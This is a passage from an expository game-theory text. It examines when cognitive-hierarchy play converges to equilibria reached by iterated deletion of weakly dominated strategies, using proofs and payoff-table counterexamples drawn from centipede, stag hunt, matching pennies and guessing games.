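The proof of the fourth step uses the fact that expected payoffs are linear in beliefs. Take a two-player game and suppose that both players' level-k types play their parts of a pure equilibrium. Let a\* be Ann's equilibrium strategy and b\* be Bob's. When Ann moves from level k to level k + 1, she keeps the same relative weights on Bob's levels 0 to k − 1 and adds some weight on his level k. Her expected payoff from any strategy s is therefore

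E_{k+1}(s) = [F(k − 1)/F(k)] E_k(s) + [f(k)/F(k)] u(s, b\*).

Ann chose a\* at level k, so a\* maximises the first term. It also maximises the second, because it is a best reply to b\*, and therefore it maximises the sum. If Ann played a\* for certain at level k, it was her only best reply to the levels below, so it remains strictly better overall even if another strategy does equally well against b\*. The same holds for Bob, and we can repeat the argument for every higher level.

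The convergence claim requires both players to have reached the equilibrium at level k. In the Battle of the Sexes, a level-1 Ann goes to the football, which is her part of one equilibrium, but a level-1 Bob goes to the ballet. If τ is above 0.5, a level-2 Ann puts enough weight on Bob being level 1 that she switches to the ballet.

With three or more players, the proof also needs an extra condition. If Ann treats her opponents' levels as independent, she has to consider that Bob may be at level k while Cara is at a lower level. Her equilibrium strategy may not be a best reply to that combination, even if it is a best reply when both are at level k and when both are at lower levels.

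#### What the claim covers

The conclusion applies only to equilibria that deletion reaches in finitely many rounds, so it does not cover the guessing game with a multiplier of two-thirds and three or more players, where deletion takes infinitely many. The abstract of an earlier version, *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, mentions only convergence to "dominance-solvable equilibria when τ is large", without specifying the kind of dominance or the number of rounds. In the published paper, Camerer and colleagues add that it is "not generally true, however, that CH converges to Nash in all games".

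### The centipede game, level by level

The four-stage centipede game illustrates the argument. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose in advance when to take the larger pile, if at all, without seeing the other's choice. As before, whoever takes at stage 1, 2, 3 or 4 gets 4, 8, 16 or 32 respectively and leaves the other a quarter as much. If nobody takes, Ann gets 64 and Bob gets 16.

The next table gives each strategy's expected payoff at levels 1 to 4 when τ = 100, with the best choice in bold.

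| Level | Ann: take at 1 | Ann: take at 3 | Ann: never | Bob: take at 2 | Bob: take at 4 | Bob: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 11.3 | **24.7** | 5.7 | **12.3** | 7 |
| **2** | 4 | **16.0** | 8.2 | 8.0 | **31.8** | 15.9 |
| **3** | 4 | **16.0** | 8.0 | **8.0** | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| **4** | **4** | 2.4 | 2.2 | **8.0** | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The choices follow from what each player thinks the other will probably do:

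- **Level 1.** Each player expects the other to choose all three strategies with equal probability. Ann never takes, because the chance of getting 64 gives her an average of (2 + 8 + 64)/3. Bob takes at stage 4, which gives him (1 + 4 + 32)/3.
- **Level 2.** Ann now expects Bob to take at stage 4 and leave her 8, so she takes at stage 3 and gets 16. Bob expects Ann never to take, so he still waits until stage 4 to get 32.
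- **Level 3.** Bob's levels 1 and 2 both take at stage 4, so Ann has no reason to change. Bob now expects Ann to take at stage 3 and leave him 4, so he takes at stage 2 and gets 8.
- **Level 4.** Ann expects Bob to take at stage 2 and leave her 2, so she takes at stage 1 and gets 4. Ann's levels 2 and 3 both take at stage 3, so Bob still takes at stage 2.

Each new level drops the strategy that weak deletion removes in the corresponding round. By level 4, both players have reached the equilibrium, in which Ann takes at stage 1 and Bob plans to take at stage 2.

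#### How large τ has to be

The levels follow this path only if τ is large enough. At level 3, Bob gives weights proportional to 1, τ and τ²/2 to Ann's levels 0, 1 and 2. Taking at stage 2 instead of stage 4 gains him 4 against level 2, but loses him 24 against level 1 and an average of 20/3 against level 0. He therefore takes at stage 2 if

4(τ²/2) > 24τ + 20/3,

which requires τ to be above about 12.3. At level 4, Ann gains 2 by taking at stage 1 instead of stage 3 if Bob is at level 3, but loses 12 if he is at level 1 or 2 and an average of 22/3 if he is at level 0. Her condition is

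2(τ³/6) > 12(τ + τ²/2) + 22/3,

which requires τ to be above about 19.9. With τ = 20, only about three players in a million are below level 4, so almost everyone plays the equilibrium.

With τ = 2, however, Ann takes at stage 3 at every level above 1, and Bob takes at stage 4 at every level above 0. Even a level-100 player thinks there are too many low-level opponents to justify stopping earlier. Convergence therefore requires the whole population to think further ahead, not just a few players at very high levels.

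Lin and Palfrey (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Extensive Form Games*, prove that play follows a similar pattern in centipede games where each pass adds a fixed amount, within certain limits, to both piles. A level-1 first mover never takes, and a level-1 second mover takes at the last stage. Higher levels never take later than lower ones, and they take at most one stage before the earliest stage at which any lower level of the other player, excluding level 0, would take. In a longer game, the first mover therefore needs a higher level to take at the first stage.

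#### Why the weight on lower levels matters

At the equilibrium, Bob gets 1 whatever he plans, because Ann takes at stage 1. At level 5, he puts nearly all the weight in his belief on Ann's level 4, which also takes at stage 1, so his choice depends on the small weight he puts on her lower levels. Those levels make taking at stage 2 slightly better than taking at stage 4, with expected payoffs of 1.28 and 1.12 when τ = 100.

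The level-k model gives the same path up to level 4 but then moves away from the equilibrium. At level 5, Bob is certain that Ann will take at stage 1, so all his plans give him the same payoff. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's version, he breaks the tie by choosing each plan with probability 1/3. Ann's best reply at level 6 is then never to take, as it was at level 1 against level 0. The cognitive-hierarchy model avoids this because its players always give some weight to the lower levels.

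The model can also depend on how we list the strategies. Weak deletion treats duplicate plans as equivalent, but adding a duplicate changes how often level-0 players choose that course of action. As Hu and colleagues explain, level-0 players who choose a stopping point pick each one equally often, while those who choose complete plans behave as if they tossed a coin at each stage. With complete plans, a level-0 Ann takes at stage 1 of this game half the time instead of a third of the time. When τ is large enough, levels 1 to 4 make the same choices either way.

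## Where the convergence claim holds and where it fails

Camerer and colleagues supported their convergence claim with a short informal argument, and nobody appears to have published a full proof or a correction. The claim is true if only the first round of deletion requires weak dominance, but play can converge to a different equilibrium if later rounds require it. The proof below and the first two counterexamples with tables come directly from the model's definitions, not from a published source.

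### A version we can prove

Suppose the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, which deletes weakly dominated strategies once and then only strictly dominated ones, reduces a finite game to one strategy per player in K rounds. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and if τ is large enough, every player at level K or above plays their equilibrium strategy. As τ grows without limit, the share of players below level K tends to zero, so play converges to the equilibrium.

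We can prove this by showing, one round at a time, that for large enough τ, players at level r or above never use a strategy deleted in the first r rounds.

**Round 1.** Players above level 0 always allow for level-0 opponents, so they never use a weakly dominated strategy, whatever the value of τ.

For a round r > 1, suppose we have already shown that players at level r − 1 or above use only strategies that survive the first r − 1 rounds. Let s be a strategy deleted in round r, and let m be a pure or mixed strategy that strictly dominates it in the remaining game. Against the surviving strategies, m does better than s by at least some d > 0, because the game is finite. Against deleted strategies, s may do better than m, but by no more than some D.

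Now take a player at any level k from r upwards, and let w be the probability this player gives to opponents below level r − 1. The expected advantage of m over s is at least

(1 − w)d − wD,

which is positive if w is below d/(d + D). In a two-player game,

w = F(r − 2)/F(k − 1) ≤ F(r − 2)/F(r − 1).

With the Poisson distribution, the factor e^(−τ) cancels from the last fraction, leaving a polynomial in τ of degree r − 2 over one of degree r − 1, so the fraction tends to zero as τ grows. For r = 2 it is 1/(1 + τ), and for r = 3 it is (1 + τ)/(1 + τ + τ²/2). Once the fraction is below d/(d + D), no player at level r or above uses s.

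The bound does not depend on k, so the same value of τ works for every level from r upwards. There are finitely many rounds and strategies, so some value of τ is large enough for all of them. With n players, the probability that at least one opponent is below level r − 1 is at most n − 1 times the bound, which also tends to zero. Camerer and colleagues' argument that higher levels stay at an equilibrium runs into difficulty with three or more players, and this proof therefore avoids that difficulty.

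Convergence also requires only that players give little weight to the lowest levels, not that they believe nearly everyone is exactly one level below them. Suppose each level is a fixed fraction as common as the one below it, and let that fraction rise from 99% to 99.9% and on towards 100%. A level-k player then gives the lowest j levels a combined weight of about j/k, which is small if k is large. Players may need a level well above r to follow round r of deletion, but nearly everyone has such a level as the fraction approaches 100%.

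### What can happen when τ is moderate

The result is about large τ, and at the values that fit experiments, players may not follow even strict deletion. Murayama (2015), in *Robust Predictions under Finite Depth of Reasoning*, gives this example, with the strategies renamed here:

| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: B** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |

Bob gets 2 from L and 1 from R whatever Ann does, so we delete R. Ann then gets 2 from T and 1 from B, so we delete B. In the notation of the proof, d = 1 and D = 4, so Ann plays T if she thinks the probability that Bob is at level 0 is below 1/5. If Ann is at level 2, she thinks this probability is 1/(1 + τ), so any τ above 4 is large enough, however level-0 players behave.

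Murayama sets τ at 1.5, so players at every level give level 0 a probability of at least e^(−1.5), or about 22%. If level-0 Bobs always play R, Ann plays B at every level. With uniform level-0 play, the problem arises at somewhat lower values of τ. At τ = 1, for instance, a level-2 Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1, and expects 2 from B and 1.75 from T.

In the level-k model, a level-2 Ann is certain that Bob is at level 1 and plays L, so she plays T. This example shows the difference Crawford and colleagues noted between the level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models. Murayama adds that if strict deletion solves a game, what level-0 players do doesn't affect high-level players in the level-k model. In the cognitive-hierarchy model, it can affect all of them.

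Liu and Ziegler (2025) show in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* that the cognitive-hierarchy model rules out little if we leave both level-0 play and the distribution of levels open. In two-player games with generic payoffs, a player at any level above 0 may choose any strategy that is a best reply to some belief, because we can assume that level-0 players behave as that belief describes and that almost everyone is a level-0 player. Without a large τ, the model therefore guarantees only the first round of deletion of strictly dominated strategies, even for players at very high levels.

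### Where later weak rounds go wrong

The claim applies to *any* equilibrium that remains after finitely many rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. But different orders of deletion can leave different equilibria, and play cannot converge to all of them.

In the earlier three-by-two game, deleting T first leads to (M, R), and deleting B first leads to (M, L). In the cognitive-hierarchy model, Ann plays M at every level above 0. Bob gets an average of 2/3 from either L or R against a level-0 Ann, and L and R also give him equal payoffs against M, so he is indifferent at every level and chooses each with probability 1/2. Play converges to the equilibrium in which Ann plays M and Bob mixes equally between L and R, which differs from both equilibria that deletion reaches.

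The claim can fail even in games where the order of deletion makes no difference, as the next game shows.

| | Bob: a | Bob: b | Bob: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: x** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: y** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Only one strategy is dominated in each round, so there is only one possible order:

- **Round 1.** For Bob, a strictly dominates c, because it gives him 1 instead of 0 against x and 3 instead of 0 against y.
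- **Round 2.** With c gone, x weakly dominates y for Ann. Both give her 1 against a, but x gives her 1 against b and y gives her 0.
- **Round 3.** Bob now faces only x, so he gets 2 from b and 1 from a. We delete a.

This leaves (x, b), a strict equilibrium. But in the cognitive-hierarchy model, every player above level 0 plays their part of a different equilibrium, (y, a), whatever the value of τ.

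At level 1, each player expects the other to choose at random. Ann gets an average of 4/3 from y and 2/3 from x, so she plays y. Bob gets 2 from a, 1 from b and 0 from c, so he plays a. At level 2, Bob plays a again because it is the best reply both to random play and to y. Ann's two strategies tie against a level-1 Bob, so her choice depends only on how they do against a level-0 Bob, and y does better. The same reasoning applies at every higher level.

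Increasing τ does not help. With τ = 20, a high-level Ann thinks there are about two chances in a billion that Bob is at level 0, so choosing y raises her expected payoff by about a billionth of a unit. She still chooses y, because players above level 0 always choose the best reply, however small its advantage.

The published argument goes wrong in its third step, which claims that level-2 players avoid strategies that are weakly dominated once others have stopped using the strategies deleted in round 1. Ann does think that nearly every Bob has stopped using c. But y is worse than x only against b and better only against c, so she avoids y only if she also thinks b is sufficiently likely compared with c. Only level-0 Bobs play b or c, and they play the two equally often.

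A small change to the game reverses the result. Suppose Ann gets 0.5 instead of 3 when she plays y and Bob plays c:

| | Bob: a | Bob: b | Bob: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: x** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: y** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

Deletion removes c, y and a in the same order and for the same reasons. But against random play, Ann now averages 2/3 from x and 1/2 from y, so she plays x at level 1. Bob still plays a at level 1. At level 2, Ann's strategies again tie against a, and level 0 breaks the tie in favour of x. Bob now expects a level-1 Ann to play x, so he switches to b if τ is above 1. The players then play (x, b) at this and every higher level.

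The two games differ only in Ann's payoff when Bob plays c, which is strictly dominated for him. Deletion gives the same result for any positive value of this payoff, but play converges to (x, b) if the payoff is below 1 and to (y, a) if it is above 1.

Level-0 behaviour matters in the same way. In the original version, Ann gains 3 from y if Bob plays c and loses 1 if he plays b. If level-0 Bobs chose b more than three times as often as c, she would play x, and play would converge to (x, b). The assumption that level-0 players choose uniformly, which Camerer and colleagues treated as a placeholder, can therefore determine the equilibrium even when almost nobody is at level 0.

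### The missing condition

To see what the claim needs, take a two-player game that deletion solves. Let s be a strategy deleted in round r, and let m be a strategy or mixture that weakly dominates it in that round. Write A_h for the average advantage of m over s against an opponent at level h. A level-k player prefers m to s if

Σ_{h<k} f(h) A_h > 0.

For any fixed k, if τ is large enough, each level below k is far more common than all lower levels combined. The sum therefore has the sign of A_h at the highest level h where A_h is not zero. For example, a level-5 player first compares how m and s do against level 4, and considers level 3 only if they tie.

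If players at level r − 1 and above use only the strategies that survive the first r − 1 rounds, m can never do worse than s against them. It may do no better, however, because they might use only strategies against which the two tie. A level-k player, with k at least r, therefore avoids s in two cases:

- **Actual play reveals the advantage of m.** Some level from r − 1 to k − 1 uses a strategy against which m is strictly better than s.
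- **Lower levels break the tie in favour of m.** All of those levels leave m and s tied, and the highest level below them that does not leave a tie favours m.

If one of these conditions is true at some level k for every strategy that deletion removes, both players play the equilibrium at that level. They also play it at all higher levels because expected payoffs are linear.

A strict round always satisfies the first condition because m is better than s against everything that survives, so the proof works for the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. In the last two tables, Bob plays a at level 1, so the second round of deletion depends on level 0. At level 0, the average advantage of x over y is −2/3 in the first game and +1/6 in the second.

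The condition can also hold when the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure does not solve the game. In the four-stage centipede game, the procedure cannot delete Bob's plan to take at stage 4 in favor of taking at stage 2, because both plans give him the same payoff if Ann takes immediately. But Ann's level-2 strategy is to take at stage 3, so Bob does strictly better by taking at stage 2. Convergence in that game therefore depends on the sequence of strategies chosen at successive levels.

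We can also describe the condition in terms of lexicographic beliefs, where later beliefs only break ties left by earlier ones. At a fixed level k, a very large τ acts like a list of beliefs that starts with level k − 1's play and ends with level 0's. Full weak deletion requires surviving strategies to come before deleted ones in the list. In the game where play converges to (y, a), b survives longer than c but does not come before it in Ann's list, because both appear only at the end, with equal probability.

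The problem can arise only if there are ties. Suppose Ann gets 0.99 instead of 1 from (y, a) in that game. Then x strictly dominates y after we delete c, so the proof applies and play converges to (x, b). But the change is so small that a level-2 Ann switches to x only if τ is above about 66. The convergence claim is therefore true for generic payoffs, but it can fail in games whose rules create ties.

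### A game of perfect information

One might hope that ties cause less trouble in games of perfect information, where weak deletion can follow backward induction. An example from Lin and Palfrey shows that the claim can fail there too. Ann first goes left or right:

- **Left.** Bob can stop, which gives payoffs of (3, 4), or let Ann choose between (1, 6) and (1.5, 3).
- **Right.** Bob can stop, which gives (2, 5), or continue. If he continues, Ann can stop at (6, 1) or let Bob choose between (10, 2) and (3, 3).

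Suppose first that both players choose complete plans in advance. If we merge duplicate plans, Ann has four and Bob has six. The next table shows the most important part of the game, where Bob stops if Ann goes right.

| | Bob: lets Ann choose on the left | Bob: stops on the left |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: left, would choose 1** | 1, 6 | 3, 4 |
| **Ann: left, would choose 1.5** | 1.5, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Ann: right** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |

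Deleting all weakly dominated plans at once takes three rounds. The first removes Ann's plan to go left and choose 1, and all of Bob's plans to continue on the right, where he would get at most 3 instead of 5. The second removes Bob's plan to let Ann choose on the left, which is weakly dominated by stopping there because stopping gives him 4 instead of 3 if she goes left. Ann then gets 3 from going left and 2 from going right, so the third round removes going right and leaves the outcome (3, 4). Backward induction gives the same outcome.

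In the cognitive-hierarchy model, a level-1 Ann goes right because she expects an average of 5 from going right and letting Bob choose if he continues, and at most 2.25 from going left. A level-1 Bob stops on the right but lets Ann choose on the left, which gives him an average of 4.75, compared with 4.5 if he stopped on both sides.

At higher levels, Bob thinks that every Ann above level 0 goes right, so his decision on the left matters only if she is at level 0. A level-0 Ann is equally likely to choose the outcome that gives her 1 and the one that gives her 1.5. Bob gets 6 from the first and 3 from the second, an average of 4.5, which is more than the 4 he would get by stopping, so he would let her choose. Ann would then get at most 1.5 from going left, so she still goes right and gets 2. Every level above 0 therefore plays (2, 5), for every τ.

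Lin and Palfrey present this as an equilibrium that conflicts with backward induction. Weak deletion also solves the game, so the equilibrium is a counterexample to the convergence claim too. As before, the claim fails because a plan that deletion has already removed, in which Ann goes left and chooses 1, breaks the tie for Bob.

### When players can learn from each other's moves

Because players who choose their plans in advance cannot learn during the game, Lin and Palfrey developed a sequential version of the model in which they can. Level-0 players choose with equal probability among the moves available at each decision point. Everyone else starts with the usual beliefs about lower levels and updates them after each move by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to levels that were more likely to make that move. Since a level-0 player might make any move, the other players never consider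 a move impossible.

If every level-1 player would have gone right, an opponent who sees Ann go left can rule out that she is level 1. Once a player rules out a level, it stays ruled out whatever moves follow. Players also account for how they will update their beliefs later in the game.

Learning does not change the outcome of the last example. Only a level-0 Ann goes left, so if Bob sees her go left, he is certain she is at level 0. He expects 4.5 from letting her choose and 4 from stopping, so he lets her choose. Ann foresees this and goes right.

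Play on the right-hand side also departs from backward induction. Under backward induction, Ann would stop and take 6 if Bob continued there, because Bob would later choose the option that gives each of them 3. But continuing gives Bob at most 3, and he could have had 5 by stopping, so only a level-0 Bob would continue. Ann therefore expects him to choose at random between giving her 10 and giving her 3. That gives her 6.5 on average, so an Ann of any level above 0 lets him choose, even if τ is very large.

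This departure rarely affects what happens. Lin and Palfrey call a move strictly dominated if its best possible result is worse for the player than the worst possible result of another available move. They prove that the probability of reaching any point that requires such a move approaches zero as the share of level-0 players approaches zero. In the example, Bob continues on the right only if he is at level 0, and then only half the time. He therefore continues there about 11% of the time when τ = 1.5 and about once in 44,000 times when τ = 10.

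The result does not guarantee the same for Ann's first move. Going left is not strictly dominated, because it can give her 3 and going right can give her 2. As τ grows, the probability of reaching the backward-induction outcome tends to zero.

#### How listing the plans can change the limit

Lin and Palfrey also consider a version in which Ann gets 8 instead of 3 if she goes left and Bob stops. Deletion and backward induction both lead to this outcome, (8, 4). But if the players choose between merged plans in advance, those at every level above 0 still reach (2, 5). In the sequential version with τ = 1.5, Ann goes left at level 1, right at level 2, and left at every higher level. Bob stops on the left from level 2 upwards, so high-level players reach (8, 4).

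Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, point out that the sequential model gives the same distribution of outcomes as a simultaneous game in which players choose between all their complete plans, including duplicates. Battigalli (2023), in *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form*, confirms that the difference depends only on how level-0 players randomise, whereas the 2022 paper attributed it to learning during the game.

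In this game, four of Bob's six merged plans continue on the right, so a level-0 Bob continues with probability 2/3. If duplicates count separately, half of his eight plans continue, so the probability falls to 1/2. This lowers the expected payoff of going right from 5 to 4.25 for a level-1 Ann. Going left gives her 4.75 either way, so she now goes left. Once some strategic Anns go left, Bob has a reason to stop there, and play converges to (8, 4) as τ grows.

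Counting duplicate plans separately speeds up convergence in centipede games. Lin and Palfrey study versions with an even number of stages, where the larger pile always exceeds the smaller by 1 and each pass adds a fixed amount c, between 1/3 and 1, to both piles. They prove that the lowest level at which a player is willing to take at or before a given stage is never higher in the sequential version than in the simultaneous version with merged plans.

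With four stages and c = 0.8, some first movers take at stage 3 if τ is above about 1.01 in the sequential version or about 1.20 in the simultaneous version. With 20 stages, the thresholds for stage 19 are about 0.01 and 0.49. A level-0 player in the sequential version has a 50% chance of taking at each turn, so an opponent who has passed nine times is very unlikely to be at level 0.

#### Forward induction

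Lin and Palfrey note that forward induction can also fail, even as the average level grows without limit. Forward induction means inferring what players intend from the options they have given up. In the earlier entry game, Ann can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter. If she enters, Bob gets 1 for matching her choice of X or Y, and she gets 3 if both choose Y.

If Ann enters, she gives up a payoff of 2, which makes sense only if she plans to choose Y. Bob should therefore choose Y as well, and Ann should enter. Weak deletion matches this reasoning and leads to (3, 1).

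In the cognitive-hierarchy model, a level-1 Ann expects 2 from staying out and 1.5 from entering and choosing Y, so she stays out. Bob therefore thinks only a level-0 Ann would enter, and she is as likely to choose X as Y. This makes him indifferent, and he chooses each with probability 1/2. Ann would enter only if she thought he would choose Y with probability above 2/3, so she stays out at every level above 0. Strategic players therefore get (2, 2) for every τ.

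### Whether deeper reasoning would help

*Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) shows that players with no limit on their reasoning can make the same choices as those in the cognitive-hierarchy model, so these failures don't necessarily come from players who stop thinking too soon.

Liu treats a player's level as a label for what that player believes about others. These beliefs are the same as in the cognitive-hierarchy model, except that they do not specify how higher-level opponents break ties. All players are rational, including at level 0, where a player's payoff is constant and so every strategy is optimal. Rationality and these restrictions on beliefs are common belief, meaning that everyone believes them, believes that everyone else does, and so on.

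Liu proves that the choices of a level-k player are settled after at most k steps of this reasoning. A level-1 player's belief is fixed from the start, so one step settles their choice. That settles what a level-2 player expects from level 1, and so on up the levels. Further steps would change nothing. For generic payoffs, the players' choices are exactly those of the cognitive-hierarchy model. Experimenters who observe only choices therefore cannot tell whether players stopped at k steps because they could not go further or because they had no reason to.

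Liu and Ziegler also consider players who complete fewer steps than their level. After n steps, the version based on the level-k model allows only strategies that survive n rounds of strict deletion, but the version based on the cognitive hierarchy can allow more.

Liu's result can fail when there are ties, as in this example:

| | Bob: c | Bob: d | Bob: e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: a** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 8, −1 |
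| **Ann: b** | −4, 2 | 3, 1 | 0, −1 |

A level-1 Bob expects a payoff of 1.5 from either c or d. In the cognitive-hierarchy model, he chooses each with probability 1/2, so a level-2 Ann plays a. Common belief in rationality does not determine how he breaks the tie. Ann could therefore believe that every level-1 Bob plays d, which makes b her best reply if τ is above 4. So Liu's procedure allows both a and b, while the cognitive-hierarchy model allows only a.

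In the game where play converges to (y, a) instead of (x, b), each player has only one best reply at every level above 0, so this ambiguity does not arise. Players who satisfy Liu's assumptions choose y and a however far they reason. For play to reach (x, b), Ann would need different beliefs about what Bob might do if he does not play a.

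## Why some games cannot be solved by deletion

The convergence claim covers only games that deletion can solve, and deletion cannot solve most games. We can often tell from a game's equilibria alone that deletion will not solve it. In other cases, deletion never starts, stops too early or never ends.

### No pure equilibrium

If deletion leaves one strategy per player, those strategies form a pure Nash equilibrium, as shown earlier. Deletion therefore cannot solve a game that has no pure equilibrium. The simplest example is matching pennies, where Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ.

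| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell of matching pennies, the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so no cell is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. Rock-paper-scissors also has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each of the three strategies with probability 1/3. Deletion cannot start in either game, because every strategy is the only best reply to something the opponent might do. For example, rock is the only best reply to scissors.

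In larger games without a pure equilibrium, deletion may remove some strategies, but if there are two players, both must have at least two strategies left at the end. Suppose Bob had only one. That strategy and Ann's best remaining reply to it would be a pure equilibrium of the remaining game. Deletion never creates equilibria in a finite game, so this would also be a pure equilibrium of the original game, which has none.

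### Two strict equilibria

In the stag hunt, Ann and Bob each choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes two people, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Bob: stag | Bob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both players hunting the stag is a strict equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. Deleting weakly dominated strategies never removes a strict equilibrium, as shown earlier, so each player keeps both strategies. For the same reason, both venues survive deletion in the Battle of the Sexes.

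In a two-player game, two different strict equilibria cannot share a strategy. If both contained the same strategy for Ann, Bob would have two different best replies to it, and neither equilibrium would be strict. In a game with ten strict equilibria, each player therefore still has at least ten strategies after deletion. For example, if Ann and Bob want to meet and have ten places to choose from, deletion removes none of the places.

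Having several equilibria prevents a solution by deletion only if at least two are strict. Suppose that a player who hunts the stag alone gets 3, the same as for hunting hare. Stag then weakly dominates hare, and one round of deletion solves the game, even though both players hunting hare is still an equilibrium.

### Best replies that form a loop

A game can have exactly one equilibrium, which is pure and strict, and still give us nothing to delete. Crawford (2014), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, gives this example:

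| | Bob: L | Bob: C | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 7, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Ann: M** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **Ann: B** | 0, 7 | 0, 5 | 7, 0 |

The equilibrium is (M, C). But Ann could play T because she expects Bob to play L, Bob could play L because he expects Ann to play B, Ann could play B because she expects Bob to play R, and Bob could play R because he expects Ann to play T. Each of these four strategies is the only best reply to another of them, and M and C are the only best replies to each other, so no strategy is even weakly dominated.

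Changing two payoffs breaks the loop. In Crawford's companion example, Bob gets 3 from R against both T and B, instead of 7 and 0. C then strictly dominates R. Without R, Ann has no reason to play B, because M gives her more against both L and C. Without B, Bob has no reason to play L, and without L, Ann has no reason to play T. Four rounds of strict deletion leave only (M, C).

### Deletion that stops partway

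Deletion can also start but stop before solving the game. In Apt's version of matching pennies, players may stand the coin on its edge as a third option, and if either does, both lose 1.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails | Bob: edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Ann: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| **Ann: edge** | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both players to choose edge, where neither can change the result alone. But heads weakly dominates edge for each player. Ann gets −1 from either strategy against tails or edge, while against heads she gets 1 from heads and −1 from edge. Deleting edge for both players, whether together or one after the other, removes the only pure equilibrium and leaves matching pennies, where no further deletion is possible.

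The equilibrium in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability survives. Weak deletion can remove every pure equilibrium of a finite game, but it always leaves at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed. John Nash proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium. The game left after deletion is finite, so it has one, and this is also an equilibrium of the original game.

Changing the payoffs slightly does not make Apt's game solvable. If both players get −0.9 when they both choose edge, that equilibrium becomes strict and we cannot delete any strategy. If they get −1.1, both choosing edge is no longer an equilibrium. Tossing a coin between heads and tails then strictly dominates edge, and deleting edge again leaves matching pennies.

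Ties can also stop deletion, as in the earlier ultimatum game. Apt and Simon give a simpler case in which one player chooses between payoffs of (0, 0) and (0, 1). That player gets 0 either way, so we can delete neither move.

### Infinitely many rounds

In a finite game, deletion always stops after finitely many rounds. If players have infinitely many strategies, it may go on forever. In the guessing game with a large group and a multiplier of two-thirds, the target is at most two-thirds of the highest number left, so each round deletes the top third. After r rounds, the highest number left is 100 × (2/3)ʳ:

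| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest number left** | 66.7 | 44.4 | 29.6 | 13.2 | 1.73 | 0.03 |

The winner depends only on relative distances from the target, so each round leaves a smaller copy of the original game, and the next round can delete the top third again. The upper limit falls below 1 in round 12, or in round 7 if the multiplier is one-half, but it does not reach 0 in any finite number of rounds in either case.

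The difficulty comes from allowing fractions. Apt describes a version in which players choose whole numbers from 1 to 100, and deletion leaves everyone choosing 1. Each round deletes every dominated number, at least one per player, so the process takes at most 99 rounds.

#### Continuing after the finite rounds

In the version with fractions, 0 is the only number that survives every finite round. For deletion to leave only 0, it needs a further stage that keeps exactly the strategies no finite round removed. Apt and Simon define weak deletion this way and call it transfinite because they number its stages with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The stage after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

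Some games need stages beyond ω. Suppose Dan watches the guessing game and bets on whether everyone will name 0. After any finite number of rounds, the players still have positive numbers available, so neither bet dominates the other. Only 0 is left at stage ω, so we can delete the bet against it at stage ω + 1. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* contains a two-player game in which deleting strategies that are never best replies also removes some strategies at stage ω + 1.

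Apt and Simon apply transfinite deletion to an infinite version of the centipede game. One player picks any even number, and the two then play a centipede game with that many stages. Every play ends, but longer games take more rounds to solve, so no finite number of rounds solves them all. Transfinite deletion still reaches the backward-induction payoffs. Apt and Simon prove that this works for any game of perfect information in which every play ends, if backward induction gives a single set of payoffs in every part of the game.

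#### When deletion leaves nothing

Deletion solves the guessing game because 0 survives every round. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) gives an example in which no strategy survives every round. Ann and Bob each name a number from 0 to 1. If either names 0, both get 0. Otherwise, each player's payoff is highest when they name half the other's number, and it falls steadily as their number moves away from that point.

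Naming 0 is weakly dominated, because it never gives more than 0 and other numbers sometimes do. Since half of the other player's number is at most 1/2, naming 1/2 weakly dominates every higher number. The first round leaves the positive numbers up to 1/2, the second leaves those up to 1/4, and so on. Every positive number is eventually deleted, and 0 was deleted in the first round, so no strategies remain. Deleting only strictly dominated strategies removes nothing, because every number gives the same payoff if the opponent names 0.

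This is surprising because the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* that these conditions guarantee that some strategies survive strict deletion. The conditions do not guarantee this for weak deletion.

In other games, such as the earlier game of naming a natural number, every strategy is dominated from the start. Crescenzi (2025), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, discusses a similar game with one player, who names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number as a payoff. If we delete the numbers above 1/2 first and then those below it, only 1/2 remains. We could leave any other number in the interval in the same way, or leave nothing.

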